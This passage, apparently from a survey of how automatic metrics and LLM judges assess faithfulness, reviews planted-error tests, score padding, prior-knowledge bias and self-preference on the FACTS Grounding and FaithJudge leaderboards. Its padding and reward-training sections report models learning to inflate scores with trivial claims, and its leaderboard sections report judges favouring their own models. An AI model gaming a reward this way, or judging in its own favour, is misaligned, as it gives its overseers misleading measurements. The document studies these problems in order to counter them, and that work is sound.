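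In BUMP, where people wrote the errors, the evaluators that were best at ranking the two summaries in a pair were often poor at detecting whether a single summary was faulty. BARTScore gave the faulty summary the lower score in 92% of pairs, more than any other evaluator, but its area under the ROC curve for detection was only 0.60. Q² ranked just 66% of pairs correctly but had the second-highest area, 0.64. Someone checking a single summary needs an evaluator that is good at detection, but a rank correlation over five versions of the same answer measures ranking.

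Ma and colleagues also found that errors made from material in the article are harder to detect. For example, one annotator changed the value of a cocaine haul from $105 million to $250 million. The number 250 appears in the article as the weight of the drugs in kilograms.

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to prompted judges. Its benchmark, FBI, contains 2,400 altered answers to general prompts. Some alterations were harmless, and the rest introduced factual mistakes, bad reasoning, poor writing or failures to follow instructions. On average, the judges missed more than half of the drops in quality.

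Most of these judges had neither a source nor a reference, so they relied on prior knowledge to catch factual errors. GPT-4 Turbo failed to lower its score for 54% of the answers with factual errors when it also had to explain the score, and for 73% when it had a detailed rubric. Sometimes the explanation mentioned the error, but the score stayed the same.

With a reference answer, GPT-4 Turbo missed only 11% of the factual errors, which is why Gharsallah and colleagues gave their judges a reference. The two figures are not directly comparable, because in the reference test a judge counted as missing an error only if it gave the faulty answer full marks. A judge that never gave full marks would therefore miss no errors. Llama 3 70B came close to this, missing 1% of the factual errors but giving full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites.

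### Long documents

The EURECOM references were at most 700 characters long. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) examined six evaluators on summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and groups of computer science papers. For each sentence of a summary, a program retrieved the most similar sentences in the source, along with the sentences around them. The evaluator scored the summary sentence against each of these passages, and the highest result became that sentence's score. The summary's score was the average over its sentences.

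The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the summaries in seven ways meant to keep them faithful, rather than planting errors. Every evaluator's scores changed to some extent. MiniCheck's were among the most stable, though it had trouble with logically equivalent negations in the legal summaries. Some of the change was legitimate, because one of the seven rewrites added a sentence copied from the source, which should raise the average score of a summary whose other sentences score lower.

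The evaluators were also less reliable on sentences that resembled many parts of the source. A sentence that sums up a whole judgment may have no single passage that supports it, so a method that keeps only the best-matching passage can mark it wrong. Wider passages made the scores steadier in some subject areas but did not solve the problem.

### Recent judges and single errors

Judges from 2026 detect most planted errors when they have the source and the error concerns the main point. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changed one fact in the passages that a model used to answer a question, then had three judges (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) compare the answer with the original passages. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%.

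The judges flagged 84.6% of the answers that adopted the false value and 66.7% of those that contained both the true and the false value. The true miss rate may be lower than these figures suggest, because a human reviewer confirmed only six of nine apparent misses. The altered fact always determined the answer to the question, so the test does not cover incidental errors, such as a wrong date, that a judge may be more likely to overlook.

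Judges do much worse when an edit makes a claim too strong. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims, such as changing "may improve performance" to "improves performance", and kept those that human annotators agreed went beyond the evidence. At a threshold where at least 90% of harmless edits didn't change the verdict, seven judges changed their verdicts on only 32% of the edits that overstated a claim. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed 21% of verdicts, while extending a claim to a new field changed 45%.

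*FACTWASH* (2026) describes a similar failure in programs that store notes for an AI system to use later. Such a program may record a rumour as a fact. Of 20 stored notes that a human labeller considered misleading, a prompted judge missed 14. Using a larger model as the judge, Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced the disagreement with the human labeller but did not eliminate it. The judges often explained that the note preserved the "core fact", so they had checked the claim but not how certain the source was.

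Omissions are even harder to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in notes of medical consultations. Depending on the prompt design, judges scored a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version in 79% to 94% of cases. For notes with a missing fact, the rate was 50% to 63%, compared with 50% by chance.

The experiment is relevant to whether a judge needs a pipeline, although an omission doesn't make a note unfaithful. Detection improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A pipeline of separate calls found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt with the same steps found 36.9%, raised false alarms on 6.2%, and cost about a tenth as much.

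## A test with corrections, harmless edits and altered sources

An evaluator's score can fall as errors accumulate even if the evaluator doesn't measure faithfulness. A planted error usually removes words that the text shares with its source, so an evaluator that only rewarded shared words would also lower its score. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024, revised November 2025), Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether six evaluators respond to faithfulness itself.

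The six include QuestEval, which compares answers to questions, MiniCheck, the small trained checker, and SummaC-Conv, which relies on an entailment model. UniEval, a trained model, answers yes-or-no questions about a summary, and AlignScore, also a trained model, scores how well a summary matches its source. The sixth is a judge, GPT-4o mini, prompted to score consistency with the source.

### Easy and hard cases

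The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict human faithfulness labels from surface features alone, so it could not check a summary's claims. The features included the share of word pairs and names that the summary has in common with the source, the similarity of their sentences, and their relative lengths.

They then used the network to sort other summaries by difficulty. A summary counted as easy if the network gave the right label with high confidence, hard if it gave the wrong label with high confidence, and medium if its confidence was low. All six evaluators did best on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv lost the most accuracy on the others. UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o mini lost less, though they also did poorly on the hard ones.

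This suggests that the evaluators rely on surface features, but wrong labels probably account for part of the drop. If an annotator mistakenly marks a nearly copied sentence as unfaithful, the network will confidently call it faithful, and the summary ends up in the hard group. An evaluator that judges it correctly is then marked wrong. *TRUE* found many wrong labels in similar datasets, and this kind of sorting would put them in the hard group.

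In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) examined how models' verdicts vary with the overlap in wording between claim and source. They ran GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three checkers from the MiniCheck family on LLM-AggreFact, and grouped the claims by the share of their word pairs that also appear in the source. All five models tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily and to accept unsupported claims that copied most of its wording. In summaries and long answers, the models caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copying.

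The amount of copying in a summary is a useful clue to its faithfulness on average, since most copied sentences are faithful. This measure misses small errors, because a sentence with one wrong date shares nearly all its wording with the source. It also penalises a model for rephrasing the source, though a summary is often meant to do that.

Checkers that read a long document in pieces have a related problem. When Godbole and Jia limited Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B to pieces of about 500 words, it accepted 6% fewer claims. It was most likely to change its verdict to "unsupported" when a claim drew its wording from more than one piece.

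Average scores hide such differences. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had similar balanced accuracy, but on 5 of 14 datasets they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while the smaller model did nearly the reverse. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one system's share of unsupported sentences by 12.9 percentage points, and a system's share of summaries with at least one such sentence by as much as 29.8 points. These models are now old, but users should still check an evaluator against human labels on their own kind of text.

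### Corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace next compared scores before and after an edit. They took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with the fewest possible changes. A good evaluator should score the corrected version higher. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in ways that should not affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing, shortening, reordering sentences or replacing words with synonyms. A good evaluator's score should barely change after these edits.

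One edit added a sentence from the source that was chosen because it was irrelevant to the summary, so the addition was faithful but corrected no errors. In a separate test, the researchers added empty phrases, such as "The document discusses". The table shows which additions and corrections raised each evaluator's scores.

| Evaluator | Human correction | Irrelevant source sentence | Empty phrase |
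|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | Little or no rise | Little or no rise | Little or no rise |
| SummaC-Conv | Little or no rise | Rise | Rise |
| UniEval | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| AlignScore | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| MiniCheck | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| GPT-4o mini | Rise | Little or no rise | Little or no rise |

GPT-4o mini did best, as the only evaluator that gave higher scores for corrections but not for the additions. QuestEval's scores didn't respond to the additions, but they didn't respond to corrections either, so it did no better than an evaluator that gives every summary the same score. SummaC-Conv did worse still, because its scores rose with the additions but not with the corrections. For several evaluators, an irrelevant sentence raised the score at least as much as a real correction.

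MiniCheck and UniEval also lowered their scores when a rewrite used "not" without changing the meaning. In one summary, the author was mistaken about the date of a test; in the rewrite, the author "did not realize" the test "was not on the day they thought". GPT-4o mini was also sensitive to such rewrites, but less so. A model wrote the rewrites and the researchers checked only some of them, so a few of the lower scores may reflect real errors.

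The rise after adding an irrelevant source sentence is less clearly a fault. If an evaluator reports the average support for a summary's sentences, adding a fully supported one should raise the average. The problem is using an average to decide whether a summary contains an error.

### How padding raises a score

The same weakness affects any claim-by-claim check that reports the share of supported claims, even if every verdict is right. Suppose the source supports k of a text's n claims, and someone adds m trivial claims that it also supports. The score changes from

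k/n to (k + m)/(n + m).

Adding m trivial, supported claims to a text in which k of n claims are supported raises the score by m(n − k) / (n(n + m)), which is positive whenever the text has at least one unsupported claim. With three of five claims supported, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Five trivial additions raise it to 8/10 = 0.8, and fifteen raise it to 18/20 = 0.9, although the same two claims remain unsupported.

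A count of unsupported claims would be 2 in all three cases. The count has the opposite weakness, because a long and careful report may contain more errors than a careless paragraph. Reporting the count with the total number of claims avoids both problems. Failing any text with an unsupported claim also makes padding useless, but causes more false alarms on long texts.

Averaging explains some of the results with empty phrases. MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the claim that water has a "structural memory" and 0.98 to the phrase "The document discusses". It gave the two together 0.49, which is their average. Similarly, in one of UniEval's examples, scores of 0.48 and 0.99 became 0.74.

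Averaging doesn't fully explain AlignScore's results. It gave 0.33 to a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 and 0.93 to a phrase asserting that the summary matched the document. Together they scored 0.76, well above their average of 0.63. Giving 0.98 to a fragment with no factual content is a separate fault.

Ramprasad and Wallace picked these examples for their effect on scores. On average, adding a phrase to a summary raised the scores given by the four affected evaluators by 0.10 to 0.15. That was often more than the gain from replacing a small summarising model with a much larger one, so a developer could move up a ranking by adding a meaningless phrase to each summary.

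Padding is different from a judge's preference for the longer of two answers, which is a bias in the verdict itself. Padding also works on stronger checks than these. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested it on FActScore in *CORE*, so their results concern factuality rather than faithfulness. They point out that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect score.

To show how easily a model could learn this, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small model, to write biographies full of obvious statements. Its score rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after the same training. The researchers also replaced about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies with false ones and added filler. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

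Their remedy, also called CORE, chooses which claims to count before anyone checks them. It gives each claim c a weight of

w(c) = −log P(c | H),

where H is a set of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from H has a weight near 0, and a surprising claim has a high one. The program then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, which removes repetition. With CORE, the score for Mistral's obvious biographies fell from 83.0% to 36.2%, and GPT-2's fell to 0.7%. Ordinary biographies lost only about four points. The adjusted score no longer measures only accuracy, however, because a text now also has to be informative to do well.

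### Padding without intent

Developers increasingly use claim-by-claim scores as rewards in training, which may teach a model to pad its answers with easy claims even if nobody intends it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model rewarded only for precision, the share of its claims that were supported. Its precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred its answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Some of the facts it gave had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance kept almost all of the gain in precision, 23.1 points, and raised the win rate to 54.4%.

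In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with this method and compared it with four others. The main part of the reward is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T the total. The 1 avoids division by zero, but it also gives longer answers a higher reward when the share of supported claims is the same. Three supported claims out of five give 3/6 = 0.50, while six out of ten give 6/11 = 0.55.

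About two fifths of the long answers contained supported but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on answers to general factual requests. Those drops are upper limits, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals.

It is less clear that training taught the models to pad. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims, precision on biographies fell by about 7 points for the untrained model and 4 points for the model trained on this reward. On the general requests, the trained model lost 15 points and the untrained model lost 13. The retraining also used only a tenth of the original number of steps. Irrelevant claims seem to be common in long answers anyway, which is a good reason to report the number of claims along with the score, as Amatya and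 colleagues recommend.

### When the source contradicts what the judge knows

GPT-4o mini passed the tests of corrections and additions, but a general model also has prior knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether this knowledge can override the source. They used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs each fact from Wikipedia with a false version and a document altered to support the false version.

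The table shows the four conditions, using a bridge that really opened in 1937.

| Condition | Source | Summary | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | True: opened in 1937 | 1937 | Yes |
| (b) | Altered: opened in 1936 | 1936 | Yes |
| (c) | True: opened in 1937 | 1936 | No |
| (d) | Altered: opened in 1936 | 1937 | No |

A judge that relied only on the source would separate (a) from (c) as clearly as (b) from (d), but the gap between GPT-4o mini's scores for supported and unsupported summaries was significantly smaller when the source was altered. It scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with true sources and in 3.1% of cases with altered sources, where the unsupported summary was true.

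So the error became about fifteen times as common but remained rare. Most sources agree with what a model has learned, so the effect on the overall error rate would be tiny. If one source in 50 contradicted the judge's knowledge, the share of wrongly ranked pairs would rise from 0.2% to about 0.26%.

The rate matters more where such conflicts are common, as in fiction, historical documents with outdated beliefs, articles about myths, and company manuals that differ from general practice. It also matters when a fact has changed since the judge's training, as with a revised drug dose. The judge may accept a summary that gives the old dose because it learned the same outdated fact as the summarising model. These errors favour a model that silently "corrects" its sources over one that reports them as written, so testing more summaries would not average them out.

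The 3.1% figure probably also understates the problem. It counts only cases where the judge preferred the wrong summary, not ties. A judge that scores one summary at a time may also pass an unfaithful one without ranking it above a faithful one. And the test covers only direct contradictions. True additions that the source doesn't mention are harder to catch, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues found when judges failed to flag an asteroid's name that was correct but missing from the source.

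### Prior knowledge in newer judges

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran a similar test on 13 judges, but with short reference answers instead of source documents. Each judge had to decide whether an answer to a question matched the reference. The researchers replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, either a plausible alternative or a random answer of the same type. The judges should then have passed an answer that matched the new reference and failed the true answer.

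The table shows each judge's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges lost the most.

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

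GPT-4o's score of 49.8% is about what a judge would get by guessing or by rejecting every answer. The most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the replaced reference. GPT-5 did far better, losing at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

The judge's prior knowledge probably causes the loss of accuracy, because the loss almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer to the question. The judges also did better on questions about fast-changing facts than on those about settled ones, probably because their prior knowledge of the changing facts was weaker. This is mildly reassuring for sources that report recent changes. Some of the random replacements were absurd, such as a person who had never played football as the answer to a question about a goalkeeper. A judge may reject those because they make no sense, so the plausible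 replacements are a better guide to ordinary use.

Instructions helped only in part. A firmer prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss on random replacements in SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2 points, though it reduced the loss on plausible replacements from 22.0 to 17.8. A loss of 66 points puts accuracy below 34%, so the judge must also have accepted many true answers that contradicted the reference. But Qwen3 did much better in the version trained to reason. Depending on the model, reasoning can evidently make a judge follow the reference more closely or rely more on its own knowledge.

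An example in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) shows why a judge might reject an answer that matches an altered source. A passage altered to contain bad advice says that people can treat most toothache at home, and recommends sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether a toothache can be treated without a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". A model's answer repeated the passage, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was harmful. That verdict is sensible if the judge's task is to protect a patient, but wrong if it is to check agreement with the passage. On 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators less (kappa 0.79) than they agreed with one another (0.90).

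Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may make worse judges in this respect. Part of their evidence is that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it had to answer from its own knowledge and the prompt included a plausible passage that contradicted it. This is weak support because the model relied too much on the passage, whereas a judge with this bias relies too little on its source. A more relevant result is that GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when it had to answer only from a passage that implausibly contradicted its knowledge. They did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge. GPT-5's results in the reference test are evidence against their suspicion, though comparing an answer with a short reference is easier than answering from a passage.

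*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of faithfulness with judges from 2026. Nine models turned lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some lists were true, some had real names and dates swapped in from other lists, and some had invented ones. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but a model wrote the true year, 1620. Judges scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its list, and the researchers scored 648 of the texts themselves.

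One judge, Kimi K3, consistently scored texts higher than the human annotators did, by an average of 0.35 points for texts from true lists and 0.16 points for texts from false lists. The difference of 0.19 points is small on a five-point scale, but it is about four times as large as the effect the researchers wanted to measure, since Kimi's scores were only 0.05 points lower for texts from false lists than for those from true ones. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored texts from false lists 0.18 points lower. With DeepSeek alone, the researchers might have concluded that models write less faithfully from false data.

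Prior knowledge may not fully explain this. The facts were obscure, and when the researchers asked Kimi to classify the texts, it labelled 44% of those from true lists as false. Neither judge was harsher than the annotators on the texts it classified as false. When the judges were told which lists were false, Kimi's scores hardly changed, while DeepSeek became more lenient and agreed less with the human labels.

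## FACTS Grounding and FaithJudge: leaderboards scored by model judges

A leaderboard ranks language models by their scores on the same tasks. When a model judge gives the scores, even a small bias can change the order, because neighbouring models are often less than a point apart. The judges also tend to come from companies that have models in the ranking. FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, averages the verdicts of judges from different companies. FaithJudge, from the search company Vectara and the University of Waterloo, uses one judge and gives it examples of errors that people have labelled.

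### How FACTS Grounding scores an answer

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,719 tasks. Each task has a document, a request written by a person, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, or roughly 1,900 words, and the longest have 32,000 tokens. Half of the tasks are private, so developers cannot train on them.

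A judge marks each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. Padding an answer therefore doesn't help, but very short answers have an advantage because they make fewer claims that could be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This reply is fully supported by the source but doesn't answer the question.

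To remove such answers, the judges also decide whether each answer addresses the request. If all three decide it doesn't, the answer counts as inaccurate. This lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 85.6% to 83.6%.

The filter probably misses most evasive answers. On 450 answers that people had labelled, each judge appears to have missed between 63% and 81% of those that failed to address the request. Since all three judges must agree to reject an answer, the filter can catch at most about 19% of these failures, the share caught by the least sensitive judge. The researchers chose this rule so that the filter would remove only the worst answers and the score would mainly reflect faithfulness.

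### How often the judges are wrong

The three judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers tried seven prompts with each judge on about 400 labelled answers, and the choice of prompt made a large difference. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on each answer, it passed 94% of the unfaithful answers. When it had to label every sentence and quote the supporting passage, it passed 32% of them, but it also failed 17% of the faithful answers, up from 1%.

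The table shows the errors each judge made with the prompt that the researchers chose for it.

| Judge | Unfaithful answers passed | Faithful answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

### What averaging does to self-preference

Jacovi and colleagues report that the judges scored their own model's answers an average of 3.23% higher than those of other models. They do not explain how they calculated this figure, but their published scores allow a rough check. The next table shows the final scores of the three models that also served as judges, averaged over the public and private tasks.

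| Model tested | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.0 | 72.0 | 81.1 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 69.8 | 83.9 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 72.8 | 77.7 | 78.8 |

Each judge gave its own model the highest score, although the margin was only about a point for Gemini and GPT-4o. Before the filter, GPT-4o scored Gemini 1.5 Pro slightly higher than itself. On average, the models received 81.2% from themselves and 78.5% from the other two judges, a gap of 2.7 points. Both averages weight every model and judge equally, so differences in overall quality and strictness cancel out. Three models are too few for a firm estimate, and later experiments use stricter controls to separate bias from quality.

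Suppose two models both deserve 80% from each of three judges, but one of them is one of those judges and gives itself an extra 3.23 points. Its scores of 83.23, 80 and 80 average 81.08, while the other model averages 80. Averaging shrinks the unfair lead from 3.23 points to 1.08, which is still more than the 0.6 points between neighbours in the table. In general, if one of n judges adds b points to a model's score, the average rises by b/n. The advantages would cancel out if every company in the ranking had a judge on the panel and all the judges favoured their own models equally, but a company without a judge gets no such boost.

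The leaderboard also combines rankings using the Condorcet method. Each of the three judges ranks the models once on the public tasks and once on the private tasks, and one model beats another if it is ahead in most of these six rankings. Each judge therefore has only two of the six votes, however strong its bias. The combined ranking put the models in the same order as their average scores.

One result still depended on a judge ranking its own model higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by four rankings to two, but two of the four came from Claude itself, and without them the models would have tied. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that wasn't one of the two models being compared, gave GPT-4o the higher average score.

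Excluding each judge's scores for its own model would not be a fair remedy, because the judges differ so much in strictness. GPT-4o's score would rise to 81.8% without its harshest judge, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's would fall to 76.6% without its most lenient one. The scores would first need to be adjusted for strictness.

GPT-4o and Claude both scored Gemini 2.0 Flash above their own developers' models, so self-preference does not explain why it came first. Their scores are good evidence for its lead, though averaging cannot remove an error that all three judges share.

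### The current version

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of FACTS Grounding in December 2025. The new version has the same tasks but a slightly different judging prompt and only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It is now one of four benchmarks in a suite, and the other three measure factuality. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, holds the private tasks and runs the tests.

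The new judges did better than the old ones on 320 labelled answers but still made many mistakes. The following counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Unfaithful answers passed | Faithful answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

With the old prompt, GPT-5 had passed 49 of the 68 unfaithful answers, so a slight change of wording more than halved its misses.

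If the judges made errors at these rates on the leaderboard, a perfectly faithful model would score about 78%, and a model with an error in every answer would score about 42%. A real difference of ten points between two models would appear as less than four. But OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%, both below 42%, so the judges' error rates clearly vary between models. Disqualified answers may account for some of the shortfall.

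In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and the newer Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 was first by late March 2026, with 76.17%. A perfect model might get only 78%, so the benchmark may have little room left to separate the best models.

The top four models in December all came from Google and OpenAI, the two companies with a judge on the panel. Averaging two judges' scores reduces a self-preference of 3.23 points to about 1.6, compared with 1.1 for three judges. Even so, 1.6 points is far less than the seven points between Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's best model, Claude 4.5 Opus (62.1%). OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored only 50.0%, so having a judge from the same company does not guarantee a high score. Cheng and colleagues published only combined scores, so the kind of check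 that was possible for the first version cannot be done here.

For the suite's trivia questions, the researchers compared a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The rankings were the same, so they used Gemini alone and averaged three of its verdicts on each answer. Matching a short answer to a known one leaves less room for self-preference than judging a long answer against a document.

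### FaithBench: summaries that evaluators disagree about

FaithJudge depends on *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier collection of labelled errors. Its summaries come from Vectara's public leaderboard, where a small trained checker called HHEM scores them. The researchers ran five evaluators, including HHEM and GPT-4o as a judge, on ten models' summaries of each passage. They kept passages where the evaluators disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed unsuitable passages, which left 660 summaries of 66 passages.

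Two or three annotators, most of them specialists, marked the errors in each summary. They used three labels:

- **Unwanted** errors contradict the passage, or add something that is neither supported nor true.
- **Benign** errors are unfaithful but true or reasonable.
- **Questionable** cases are those on which readers may reasonably differ.

The ranking depends on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted errors in 49% of its summaries, which put it fourth of the ten models. When all three kinds of label were counted, the figure rose to 84% and Claude tied for seventh. It ranked lower under the strict definition of faithfulness because of additions that readers might welcome.

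The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a summary was faithful or had an unwanted error (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75), but only after discussion. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

The best evaluator, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of only 58%. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the summaries. If five evaluators split three to two on every summary, at least two are wrong each time, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 60%. But GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck took no part in the selection and also scored between 50% and 58%, so the summaries are in fact hard to judge. These low scores are a poor guide to how well evaluators do on ordinary text.

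### FaithJudge: showing the judge known errors

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used FaithBench's labels to guide a model judge called FaithJudge. Before FaithJudge assesses a new summary, it receives other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the wrong words and labelled the type of error. The researchers tested it by having it judge each FaithBench summary with the other nine summaries of that article as examples.

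The table compares FaithJudge's balanced accuracy with that of the same models using a plain prompt from FACTS Grounding. It covers only summaries that the annotators considered faithful or labelled as having unwanted errors.

| Judge | Plain prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.2% | 73.2% |
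| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

The examples helped every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers also included the benign and questionable cases and counted them as unfaithful, o3-mini's accuracy fell to 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the plain prompt. The gain was smaller on RAGTruth, a dataset not selected for disagreement between evaluators. There it ranged from about four points for question answering to ten for business descriptions.

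With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. It passed 50 of the 84 summaries with benign errors. This fits the earlier evidence that judges often overlook true additions.

One example from Tamber and colleagues concerns an explosion at a chemical plant in China. The article describes the plant's product as "reportedly carcinogenic", but Grok 3's summary calls it carcinogenic. The summary also says the plant "was relocated from Xiamen", although it had only been planned there. FaithJudge flagged both errors.

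The labelled examples may have helped the judge. Ding and colleagues quote a different summary of the same events that also has the plant "relocated from Xiamen", so different models do make the same mistakes. If an example contains the same error, the judge only has to recognise it. Newer models may make errors that none of the labelled summaries contain, and the test on ten models from the same period could not measure how well FaithJudge detects those. The method also cannot check summaries of a new document until people have labelled several, which is acceptable for a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles but not for everyday use.

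FaithJudge matched the human ranking of FaithBench's ten models more closely than Vectara's older leaderboard did. It put six of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, while the older leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order. On the wider FaithJudge leaderboard, GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better than the much stronger GPT-4o, with errors in 14.9% of its responses compared with 15.9%. The researchers acknowledge that a model could avoid errors by copying the article. FaithJudge counts a response as unfaithful if it doesn't meaningfully summarise the article, but a dull and cautious summary can still score well.

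### Why FaithJudge has one judge

Tamber and colleagues also tested whether FaithJudge needed a panel of judges. They had three models judge one another's responses to 511 tasks, with labelled examples in each case. The table shows how many responses each judge considered unfaithful, so lower numbers are better.

| Model tested | o3-mini as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
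|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked its own model first. On average, judges found 68.3 unfaithful responses from their own model, while the other judges found 70.5 from the same models. The difference is about 0.4% of the tasks, compared with 2.7 points by the same calculation for FACTS Grounding. The labelled examples may reduce the influence of a judge's own preferences, but the cause is uncertain because the two leaderboards used different models and tasks.

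A majority vote of these three judges had higher balanced accuracy than o3-mini alone on three of four sets of tasks, by 0.7 to 3.1 points. On the fourth, it was 1.6 points lower. In the earlier FaithBench test, a vote of o3-mini and three weaker judges reached 80.2%, compared with 84.0% for o3-mini alone. Voting seems to help when the judges are about equally good, but weaker judges can outvote a better one.

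The researchers kept o3-mini as the only judge to save computing costs, and plan to replace it when a better one is available. They would then have to rescore every model, because scores from different judges are not comparable. Gemini flagged 31 of its own responses, while Llama flagged 71 from the same set.

### When models dispute the human labels

Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench, and *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, May 2026) suggests that older datasets contain many more. In that study, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the CNN/Daily Mail summaries from the QAGS test and the summaries in SummEval. Each model gave a reason for its verdict and quoted the first error it found. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 41 of the 235 QAGS summaries and 242 of the 1,600 SummEval summaries.

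Two of the researchers then reviewed all 41 QAGS cases and the first 100 from SummEval. They worked separately and could see the original label and both models' verdicts, reasons and quotations. They agreed with each other on 88% of the QAGS cases and 83% of the SummEval cases, then discussed the rest.

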